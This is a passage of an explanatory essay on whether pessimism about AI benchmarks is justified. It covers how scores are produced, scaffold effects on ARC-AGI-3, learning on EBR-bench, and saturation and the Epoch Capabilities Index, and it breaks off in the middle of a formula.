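# Whether pessimism about AI benchmarks is justified, and what benchmark scores say about economic usefulness

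## Benchmark scores and two kinds of pessimism

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that people use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to respond to written instructions, or agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, graduate science, programming, law and office work. Developers and regulators use such evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to release, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), and companies use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks.

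Some people see low benchmark scores, or scores that have stopped rising, and conclude that AI has run into limits. Others distrust the scores however high they go. These two kinds of pessimism are hard to tell apart without some idea of where a score comes from.

### From task to score

Take an exam question. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, each with four options. The evaluator puts a question and its options into a template, a short text with instructions to pick one option and give its letter at the end. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A small program then searches the response for the letter and compares it with the key. The score is the share of questions the model got right, so each question is worth about half a percentage point and blind guessing would earn about 25%. The same model may answer the same question differently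 on another attempt, which is why evaluators usually run a set like this between 8 and 32 times and take the average, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks.)

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) includes this example from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client as an Excel file. The manager has the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, but has to search the web for certain World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

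A language model by itself only produces text. To look up the standards and make a spreadsheet, it needs a scaffold (often called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The model outputs a search request, the scaffold runs the search and returns the results, and the model uses them to choose its next request, until the file is finished. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The same model may get a different score in a different scaffold. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance through tools, time, budget and instructions, and evaluators vary a lot in how much of it they do.

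Grading the quote is harder than grading the exam question, because two good quotes can look quite different. A program could check the total, but not whether a client would accept the quote. An expert can compare the AI's file with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. The share of tasks on which the AI's output is judged at least as good is the win-or-tie rate. Alternatively, a second language model can check the file against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Human judging is slow and expensive, and it used to be out of the question for benchmarks with a thousand items. Model judging is cheap, but somebody has to check that the model's judgments agree with those of human experts.

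In either example, the final number is the share of tasks solved in one particular collection. It can loosely rank systems and mark milestones, but it is not a fraction of the way to any larger goal. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* points out that solving half the problems in a mathematics benchmark does not put anyone halfway to automating mathematics.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, which is what people want to know about but can't observe directly. For the exam question the phenomenon is something like scientific reasoning, and for the quote it is competence at office work. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon. The idea comes from psychological testing, where the phenomena were things like personality,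 and its use in AI is still inconsistent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. The American standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

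### Pessimism about AI and pessimism about benchmarks

Pessimism about AI, as discussed here, is the inference from benchmark scores that AI has a limit in some area. The evidence is that systems do badly on a benchmark or have stopped improving on it. The inference also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of something AI would have to be good at, and that the evaluators got roughly the best out of the systems. When agents completed fewer than 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance work, Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* called the result a "sharp reality check". That is a natural reading and may be right, but it depends as much on whether the evaluators got roughly the best out of the agents as on the score.

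Pessimism about benchmarks is a view about the instrument, and it comes in two versions which people often run together.

One kind of pessimism is that benchmarks saturate too fast: the best systems soon score so near the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The host of an Epoch AI podcast argued roughly that builders now spend months, and sometimes millions of dollars, on a benchmark that may last only a year or two even if it is very good, and that AI progress may make it obsolete by the time it is ready. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks this is too pessimistic. The money at stake in AI has grown along with the cost of testing it, and a new benchmark can be built from any task that somebody wants done today and that an AI system still can't do after half a day's work on eliciting it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that only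 one recipe has run out, which is text-only questions that are easy to grade, quick to do and still beyond AI but not beyond experts. There is plenty of room for benchmarks that drop any one of those conditions, though they cost more.

The other kind of pessimism is that benchmarks miss what matters, so even a perfect score would leave people badly informed about the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" and finds that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how systems behave in real use. The "benchmark-reality gap" is a common name for the difference between what a score leads people to expect and what the system then does. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, admits he is drawn to this pessimism. He says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much larger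 effects on the economy and society than the ones that came. Burnham replies that people expected more from benchmarks than they ever should have, and that the world has in fact reacted to AI on a large scale. Adamczewski grants that he was naive but suspects there is more to it, since the same surprise keeps recurring. It may be inherently difficult to turn long, messy work into something anyone can score. He concludes that people will keep being a bit wrong about what each new benchmark means, not that benchmarks are useless.

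A person can be pessimistic about AI without being pessimistic about benchmarks, or the reverse. Someone may think the Remote Labor Index is an excellent test and be pessimistic about AI because of its results. Someone else may think benchmarks are no longer useful because AI is improving so quickly that every test soon becomes too easy, a view that is close to optimism about AI.

Holding both kinds of pessimism is possible but awkward. If scores carry little information about the world, so do low scores. As an invented example, suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has hit a limit in some kind of work. She expects a low score 90% of the time if there is a limit and 10% of the time if there isn't, so seeing a low score should move her to 90%. Now suppose a critic persuades her that benchmarks are so poorly run, or so poorly matched to the work, that a capable system would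 score low 60% of the time. The same low score should then move her only to 60%.

Whether a flaw in benchmarks weakens the case that AI is limited depends on the flaw. Some critics say that benchmarks flatter AI, because answers have leaked into the training data or because the tasks are tidier than real work. If they are right, a low score is still evidence of limits, since the system scored low despite the help. The case is weaker when a good system could also score badly, because of broken tasks, a poor scaffold, or a grader that rejects correct work. Saturation weakens arguments from flat scores, because systems near the top of the scale will show little change whether or not they are still improving. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range. That range has a lower end too. When every task is too hard for every system, a system that is close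 to succeeding and one that is far from it both score about zero.

A person can also be pessimistic about both benchmarks and AI if her evidence for AI's limits comes from other sources, such as economic statistics or watching systems at work, and she doesn't also rely on benchmark scores.

### One job, with and without AI

Many of these disagreements are about what "useful" means. Suppose, for example, that the account manager takes three hours to prepare a quote by hand. With an AI system, she spends 15 minutes explaining what she wants and 30 minutes checking the draft. If the draft is bad, she throws it away and does the job by hand. This is assistance, in which the AI does part of the job while a person assigns, checks and combines the work.

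The economic utility of the system is the value it adds to paid work after the costs of running, checking and correcting it. In the example, leaving aside the running cost, it is positive whenever

(chance of a good draft) × 180 minutes > 45 minutes,

that is, whenever more than one draft in four is good. At one in two, she saves 45 minutes a quote on average. These figures are made up, but the shape of the sum is general, and it has a consequence that is easy to overlook. A system that fails half the time may still be worth paying for. The sum also assumes that her half hour of checking catches every bad draft. A wrong price that reaches the client could cost far more than the time she saved.

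Full automation would mean that the AI does the whole job from start to finish, at an acceptable standard, with no person in the work. Then nobody is there to throw away the bad drafts, so reliability counts for much more. Anthropic's guide gives the arithmetic: an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). And the job includes a good deal besides quotes. The manager finds out what the clinic needs when its first email is vague, she knows which discounts her director will approve, and she notices that the price sheet is last year's. The benchmark version leaves all of this out. It is a self-contained task, one whose instructions and materials include all that is needed and which the system does in one go, without questions or feedback. (In the quote example the web search for the standards is part of what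 is provided.)

### Four claims that a score may support

Suppose now that a system does very well on a benchmark of tasks like the quote. People use such a result to support at least four claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. The system can do these tasks.
2. It can do similar tasks.
3. It is useful at work.
4. It can replace a worker.

None of these claims follows from the score alone. Even to say that the system can do the tasks in the benchmark, a reader must assume that the graders judged correctly and that the system did the work rather than finding or remembering the answers. For a low score, the reader must assume that the tasks were possible and that the system had a fair chance at them.

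Inferring from a benchmark score that a model will do well on similar tasks assumes that the benchmark is a representative sample of something wider. Burnham thinks this is usually safe if the inference is modest. A model that does well on GPQA-Diamond will, unless it cheated, do well on another self-contained science problem of the same sort. Adamczewski worries that nobody can say exactly what counts as the same sort, for example whether preparing a quote with an out-of-date price sheet is similar to preparing one with a correct sheet. Benchmark names add to the problem. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *“AI now beats humans at basic tasks”: Really?*, warns that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. A system may have practised on near-identical items or may be using accidental cues in the questions, and exam results need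 not go along with practical skill in machines as they do in people.

A benchmark score is evidence of usefulness at work only if people are paid to do similar tasks in a similar form, and if the gain exceeds the cost of running the AI and checking and correcting its work. These conditions depend on workplaces as much as on AI, so even a carefully built benchmark can't establish them. To conclude that AI could replace a worker, one must also assume that the job consists only of such tasks, or that the AI can also do the work that connects them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists this issue first, under "Can AI do my job?", and describes it as whether AI can go from narrowly scoped tasks to messier, open-ended jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes testing this directly by listing the things a particular person does at work and trying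 an AI system on them at regular intervals.

Enthusiasts and pessimists both skip steps here. When OpenAI published GDPval, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, went from reporting that systems came close to humans on its tasks to predicting that "Extremely strange things will happen to the economy!" That may be right, but it depends on the assumptions about costs and about whole jobs, which a score on self-contained tasks doesn't establish. Pessimists make a similar mistake when they conclude that a system is no use at work because it fails these tasks. The account manager's sum shows that a system can be useful without passing most of them. So although the four claims are in order of boldness, not every one strictly depends on the one below it.

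The discussion below follows the order of the claims. It starts with low scores and flat scores, which both raise the question of what systems can do at all. It then turns to benchmarks built from paid work, where the main question is how closely the tasks resemble the work they came from. Next, it covers the link between scores and usefulness, and then the difference between doing tasks and doing a job. It ends with firms' output and economic statistics, which measure AI's effects at work without relying on benchmarks.

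## When a low score shows a limit

In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that ordinary people can work out without instructions. Less than six months later, a newer system scored 99.9% in a different scaffold. The earlier score had seemed to show that AI can't learn unfamiliar things. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the benchmark, came close to saying so at the launch, when it contrasted systems that follow instructions with ones that could "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt" in new situations.

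A low score shows a limit only if four conditions hold: the tasks are sound, the evaluators got roughly the best performance the systems could give, the tasks represent some wider ability, and the obstacle will last. Someone who only means "not yet" can drop the last condition, but people who speak of a limit usually mean that the obstacle will last.

### Whether the tasks are sound

A task is sound if a capable test-taker could do it and the grader would give credit for doing it. ARC-AGI-3 is strong on this point. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores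 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates, from the logs of the human tests, that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of hard mathematics problems, that fixed errors in 42% of all the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, went from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may therefore have been correct answers marked wrong. But faulty problems can't explain a score near zero. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a capable system could have scored 58%. Faulty problems matter more when scores stop rising near the top, a case discussed below with flat scores.

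### ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out by trial and error what these actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so knowledge from reading is of little use.

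The score depends on how few moves the player needs. For each completed level it is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²,

where the human figure comes from a good but not exceptional tester, and a system that beats it earns only a little extra. A system that takes ten times as many moves as the human gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more: in a game of five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. So 0.50% doesn't mean that the system solved one game in 200. A system that finished only the first level of every game, in four times the human number of moves, would score about 0.4% (a sixteenth of a fifteenth).

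In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The foundation gave them almost no scaffold. It told them that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, and it carried their replies over from turn to turn. It wanted to measure how well the models adapt, not how well people write scaffolds. It had earlier hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried those scaffolds on the others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with such a scaffold. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without one. The foundation concluded that hand-made scaffolds don't transfer, which seems right. But the 0.0% in the first game was a poor guide to what the model could do with help.

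In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the company's researchers examined the model's games to see why. After every move, the scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but the mechanism is plausible, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also learn slowly. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons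 fair.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the model's launch day in September, reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

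The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two scaffolds, a mistake the outlet had made itself. On the same scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The 99.9% is more relevant to deciding whether AI has a limit, because one success in a fair setup is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do the task. A setup is fair in this sense if the scaffold doesn't contain the solution, and letting a model keep its own thoughts doesn't give it the solution.

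The scaffold caused some of the failure in March, but probably not most of it. If Opus 4.6 had tripled its score, as Sol did, it would have reached only 1.5%. And Astra did far better than earlier models in the same plain scaffold, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal.

Elicitation can also inflate a system's score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports each score as the maximum over all effort settings. Fortune (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", a known industry practice of re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. Picking the best setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, including the one with no extra reasoning. But with the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

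The 99.9% run also cost about $340 a game across the test set's 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

### What the games stand for

In the same month that Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI credited it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory, and with finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. If that is right, its failure at the puzzle games didn't reflect a general weakness in reasoning, or even in playing games.

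ARC Prize cautions that the games behind the high score have fixed rules and closed goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human). The same caution should apply to low scores. If the games are too unlike the real world for a score of 99.9% to show that AI can adapt to unfamiliar situations, then a score of 0.50% didn't show that it can't.

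A low score on an easy test is better evidence about people than about AI, because what is easy for people isn't always easy for machines. A sceptic can argue that the games are an easy case of learning something new, so anyone who fails them will surely fail harder cases, while anyone who passes may still fail those. This is a good argument about people, but a model that can prove theorems and still loses at games with coloured squares is a counterexample for AI.

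### How long low scores have lasted

The table compares early and recent scores on four benchmarks where scores started near zero. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of static puzzles. Each shows the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects.

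| Benchmark | Early score | Latest score | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | No known change of tasks, but models may have trained on similar ones |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100.00% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) | Probably the scaffold; in the plain one, Astra had 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Task set: 50 original problems, then 43 in the corrected version |
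| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (early 2025) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | Tools: none at first, allowed in the latest score |

The early ARC-AGI-2 score is from eWeek, and the November scores are from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*. That list gives GPT-6 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, close to its Provider Adapter score, so GPT-6.2's 100% probably comes from a similar scaffold. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best launch score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at about 5%. The other two September figures come from OpenAI's announcement, and readers should treat them as approximate. The Next Web notes that, after publication, OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

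Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in stages. When the 2025 competition ended, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and a system the company Poetiq had built on top of Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at a cost of $30 per task.

None of the caveats in the last column is large enough to undo the trend. A reader who took the early scores as lasting limits would have been wrong within 20 months on three of these four benchmarks, and at best half right on Humanity's Last Exam. However, this progress was made by the strongest systems. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

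### Whether the record is a fair sample

People who build benchmarks want scores to start low, because a test that AI systems already pass is hardly worth building. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its 2025 competition, describes every version of ARC as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low first score is therefore partly a result of how people choose tasks, and it would happen for as long as AI remained bad at something.

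A second selection effect favours the optimist, because people like to repeat the stories of benchmarks whose scores went from very low to very high. A fair test would take every benchmark that started low and follow it for the same length of time. OpenAI's table for Astra is a rough substitute, because it includes some tests on which scores barely rose. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, the score rose from 22.4% for Sol to 64.6% for Astra. But on LifeSciBench it rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, and on an internal medicinal chemistry test from 47.4% to 49.3%. Two months is too short to call these limits, and a company chooses which tests to put in its own announcement. Still, the results show that AI doesn't improve at everything as fast as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Progress has also been slow on Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2%, below Fable 5.1.

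### Learning a board game by practice

For a while, the best counterexample was a test of learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which AI agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know it from training, and it needs very little spatial reasoning. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. An expert human achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far lower and were no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start.

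Epoch also looked at how the models failed. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and a random player takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds a day as the expert. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, even though the guide was close to an answer key. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Other scaffolds made no significant difference in a few informal trials.

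This was a careful case for a limit, and Epoch still warned that somebody might find a simple way to get better play. Three months later the picture had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, says that frontier models now do better on average than the median human and occasionally match the best one. (The human group was small: 13 people from the networks of the benchmark's makers.)

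Some of that improvement came from exploiting one overpowered card. Astra used it to get a perfect score on over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing reports by one of the benchmark's developers. Epoch then banned the card. The best human player had used it too, so it was a legitimate discovery, but finding one strong card isn't the broad learning Epoch hoped to measure.

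There is also more direct evidence of learning. Epoch compares an agent's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Elicitation also affected scores. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, concluded in July that the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". Epoch found that changing when the scaffold condenses an agent's history moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, and that the best setting for GPT-5.5 was a bad one for Claude Fable 5.

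So the claim is now that AI learns modestly from practice, rather than not at all. That weaker claim still has some support, since Epoch saw little benefit from extending a run from 10 playthroughs to 18. ByteDance, a Chinese company that develops its own models, is more optimistic. *EdgeBench*, by its Seed team, reports that agents' learning speed on the team's own benchmark appears to double roughly every three months.

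### The case that AI's skills are narrow

The most serious sceptics accept that scores are rising but think the rises are weak evidence of general ability. In *ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, and his colleagues argue that today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on answers. Human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. A company can therefore raise a score by having a model generate millions of tasks like those in the benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The model has then practised on something close to almost every task the benchmark could contain, so it hardly needs to adapt to anything new.

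Chollet's team think this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's matching of numbers to colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score the exposure explains.

If they are right, scores should fall back to near zero on a new kind of test, and that is roughly what happened. ARC Prize lists Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long made a similar argument about neural networks in general, that they do well on problems close to the examples they learned from and badly on problems further from them.

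Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, adds evidence that models can fail when familiar tasks change slightly. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of publicly available physics questions but 26% of newly generated ones. In tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, it scored nearly 100% on some versions and zero on slightly different ones. Fodor is also unimpressed by FrontierMath, because its graders check a numerical answer and not the reasoning, so a model might find the answer by sophisticated guessing.

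This is a strong case, but the near-zero starting scores support it less than they seem to. A designer who searches for tasks that AI can't do will find some whether AI's skills are narrow or merely incomplete. Later results are more informative. Astra did well on games that the foundation had kept private and deliberately made unlike the public ones. OpenAI may have trained it on many other games, so the result isn't conclusive, but drilling on the test itself is a less likely explanation than it was for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize now describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

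There is other evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Systems have also improved at an unpublished set of Epoch AI puzzles, which come from a game it doesn't name and which developers are unlikely to have trained on. On MirrorCode, a benchmark where AI rebuilds large programs, systems do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Fodor's examples mostly concern models from 2024 or earlier. As for guessing, mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and OpenAI has published one, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best figure was 240.

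People still disagree about where the improvements come from. If AI learns each new skill only when a company collects data and builds graders for it, AI could keep beating benchmarks while staying poor at the many tasks nobody has invested in. If training in some areas improves performance in all of them, AI will get better at the neglected tasks too. A rising score on a popular benchmark is consistent with both explanations, so the evidence has to come from tasks that developers had no reason to prepare for.

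Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize team expected that AI would need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, but Astra, in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This record is a reason to distrust anyone who is confident that a particular low score will last. It doesn't cover the consequences of progress, which Adamczewski, as described above, overestimated.

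### What would support a real limit

A low score is better evidence of a limit when more attempts to raise it have failed. Those attempts should include models from several companies, run in scaffolds that keep the models' memory and give them suitable tools. In March, ARC-AGI-3 included models from four companies, but its only official scaffold discarded the models' reasoning.

It is harder to judge whether a low score shows a limit when the cause is a small budget. Epoch says that experiments that give models more time to think tend to find logarithmic gains at best. If every tenfold increase in spending added 10 percentage points, for example, raising a score from 20% to 80% would cost a million times as much. That is a practical limit today, but it may not be one for long, because running costs fall and a better-trained model may start from a higher score.

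Easier versions of a task help to show whether a low score reflects a real limit or only the difficulty of the version tested. On SpireClimb, Epoch's benchmark based on the card game Slay the Spire, the best systems win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Those systems can clearly play the game, even though they lose most games at the hardest setting. Losing at every setting, even with help, would be stronger evidence of a real limit.

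EBR-bench met many of these conditions in July, but scores still began to rise within three months. It lacked a known cause for the low scores. Fatigue and poor deck choice explain where the agents lost points, but not why they failed to learn from losing them, so nobody could say whether the next model would have the same trouble.

If Chollet's explanation is right, models should keep failing where they have little relevant training and nobody can give them exact feedback. Epoch also considers it an open question how well AI's skills carry over to work that is hard to check. Much paid work is hard to check, including many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although scores on that index have risen too. If several companies' models kept failing at such work for two or three more generations, even with good scaffolds and on easy versions of the tasks, the case for a limit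 would be much stronger than it was for ARC-AGI-3 in March.

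## When a flat score shows a slowdown

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems on which most AI companies reported scores for a time. After big early jumps, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A nearly flat score has three possible causes. AI may have stopped getting better at what the benchmark tests. The tasks may be so easy or so hard for current systems that real improvement hardly moves the score. Or some tasks may be faulty, which caps the score below 100% even for a perfect system. A flat score shows a slowdown in AI only if the second and third causes have been ruled out.

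### How steady progress can look like a slowdown

Test designers often use a simple formula for how a score depends on ability. If every task in a benchmark is equally difficult, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where exp is the exponential function. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose that AI improves in equal steps, from 3 below the difficulty to 3 above it:

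| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Ability rose by the same amount at every step, but the score gained 7, 15 and 23 points on the way to 50%, then 23, 15 and 7 points after it. Someone who saw only the later gains would probably conclude that AI progress was stalling, while someone who saw only the earlier ones might conclude that there had been a breakthrough. The last step also matters more than it appears to, because it cut failures by more than half, from 12% to 5%.

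A flat score in the middle of the range is better evidence of a slowdown than one near either end, because the curve is steepest in the middle. LifeSciBench is a plausible example. Its score stayed at about 60% from Sol to Astra, while one step of ability would have raised it to about 80%.

Real benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty, though, and this can produce a plateau at any score. On a benchmark with 60 easy tasks and 40 extremely hard ones, systems would soon reach 60% and stay near it until they could solve some of the hard tasks, even if they were improving quickly. Ruling this out requires checking which tasks the systems fail and how badly.

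### One scale made from many tests

If each benchmark only registers improvement over a limited range, an obvious remedy is to join several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this. Epoch AI estimates one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, that together best fit all the scores it has:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

The slope is large when a small gain in ability moves the score a lot.

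In a made-up case with a slope of 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middling model scores 95%, which puts them about three steps apart. On a hard benchmark, the middling model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, which puts them about two steps apart. The new model is therefore about five steps above the old one. Neither benchmark could measure that gap alone, because the old model would score under 1% on the hard one and the new model would score over 99% on the easy one.

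The ECI has not flattened. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Meanwhile, several of the individual benchmarks reached their ceilings.

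The main objection to the index is that its scale has no natural unit. An hour is the same length whoever measures it, but nothing outside the formula makes the step from 140 to 150 the same size as the step from 150 to 160. The problem is easy to see by rewriting the first formula above. Let A = exp(ability) and B = exp(difficulty). Then

score = A / (A + B),

and every score comes out exactly as before. But a model that gains one unit of ability each year on the old scale multiplies its A by about 2.7 each year on the new one. So the same scores fit a story of steady progress and a story of exponential progress. No amount of benchmark data can choose between them, because the two versions predict the same results.

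The ECI alone can't establish whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because stretching its scale can turn one into the other. But as long as the stretching keeps the models in order, it can't turn a rise into a standstill. The index is still decent evidence that progress hasn't stopped, at least on the sorts of tasks that people put into benchmarks.

The choice of tests also affects the trend. Around 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark builders began to publish more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Some of the acceleration after April 2024 may come from testing models on what they had just become good at. The formula is meant to allow for differences between benchmarks, but it assumes that all their curves have the same basic shape.

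A newer claim of acceleration comes from inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its report in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate covers one company, and because it is a ratio of two slopes, it has the same problem with units. It also depends on models that the public can't use, and a trend in public scores partly reflects what companies decide to release. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a story of steady progress with a single jump at Claude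 Mythos, but not once the internal models are added.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear repeatedly in the reports that AI developers publish with their models. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The distinction matters here because five models that all score about 30% still have plenty of room to improve on the test.

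Their index for saturation starts from the gap between the best model and the fifth best. They divide this gap by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance, and call the result R. The index is

exp(−R²),

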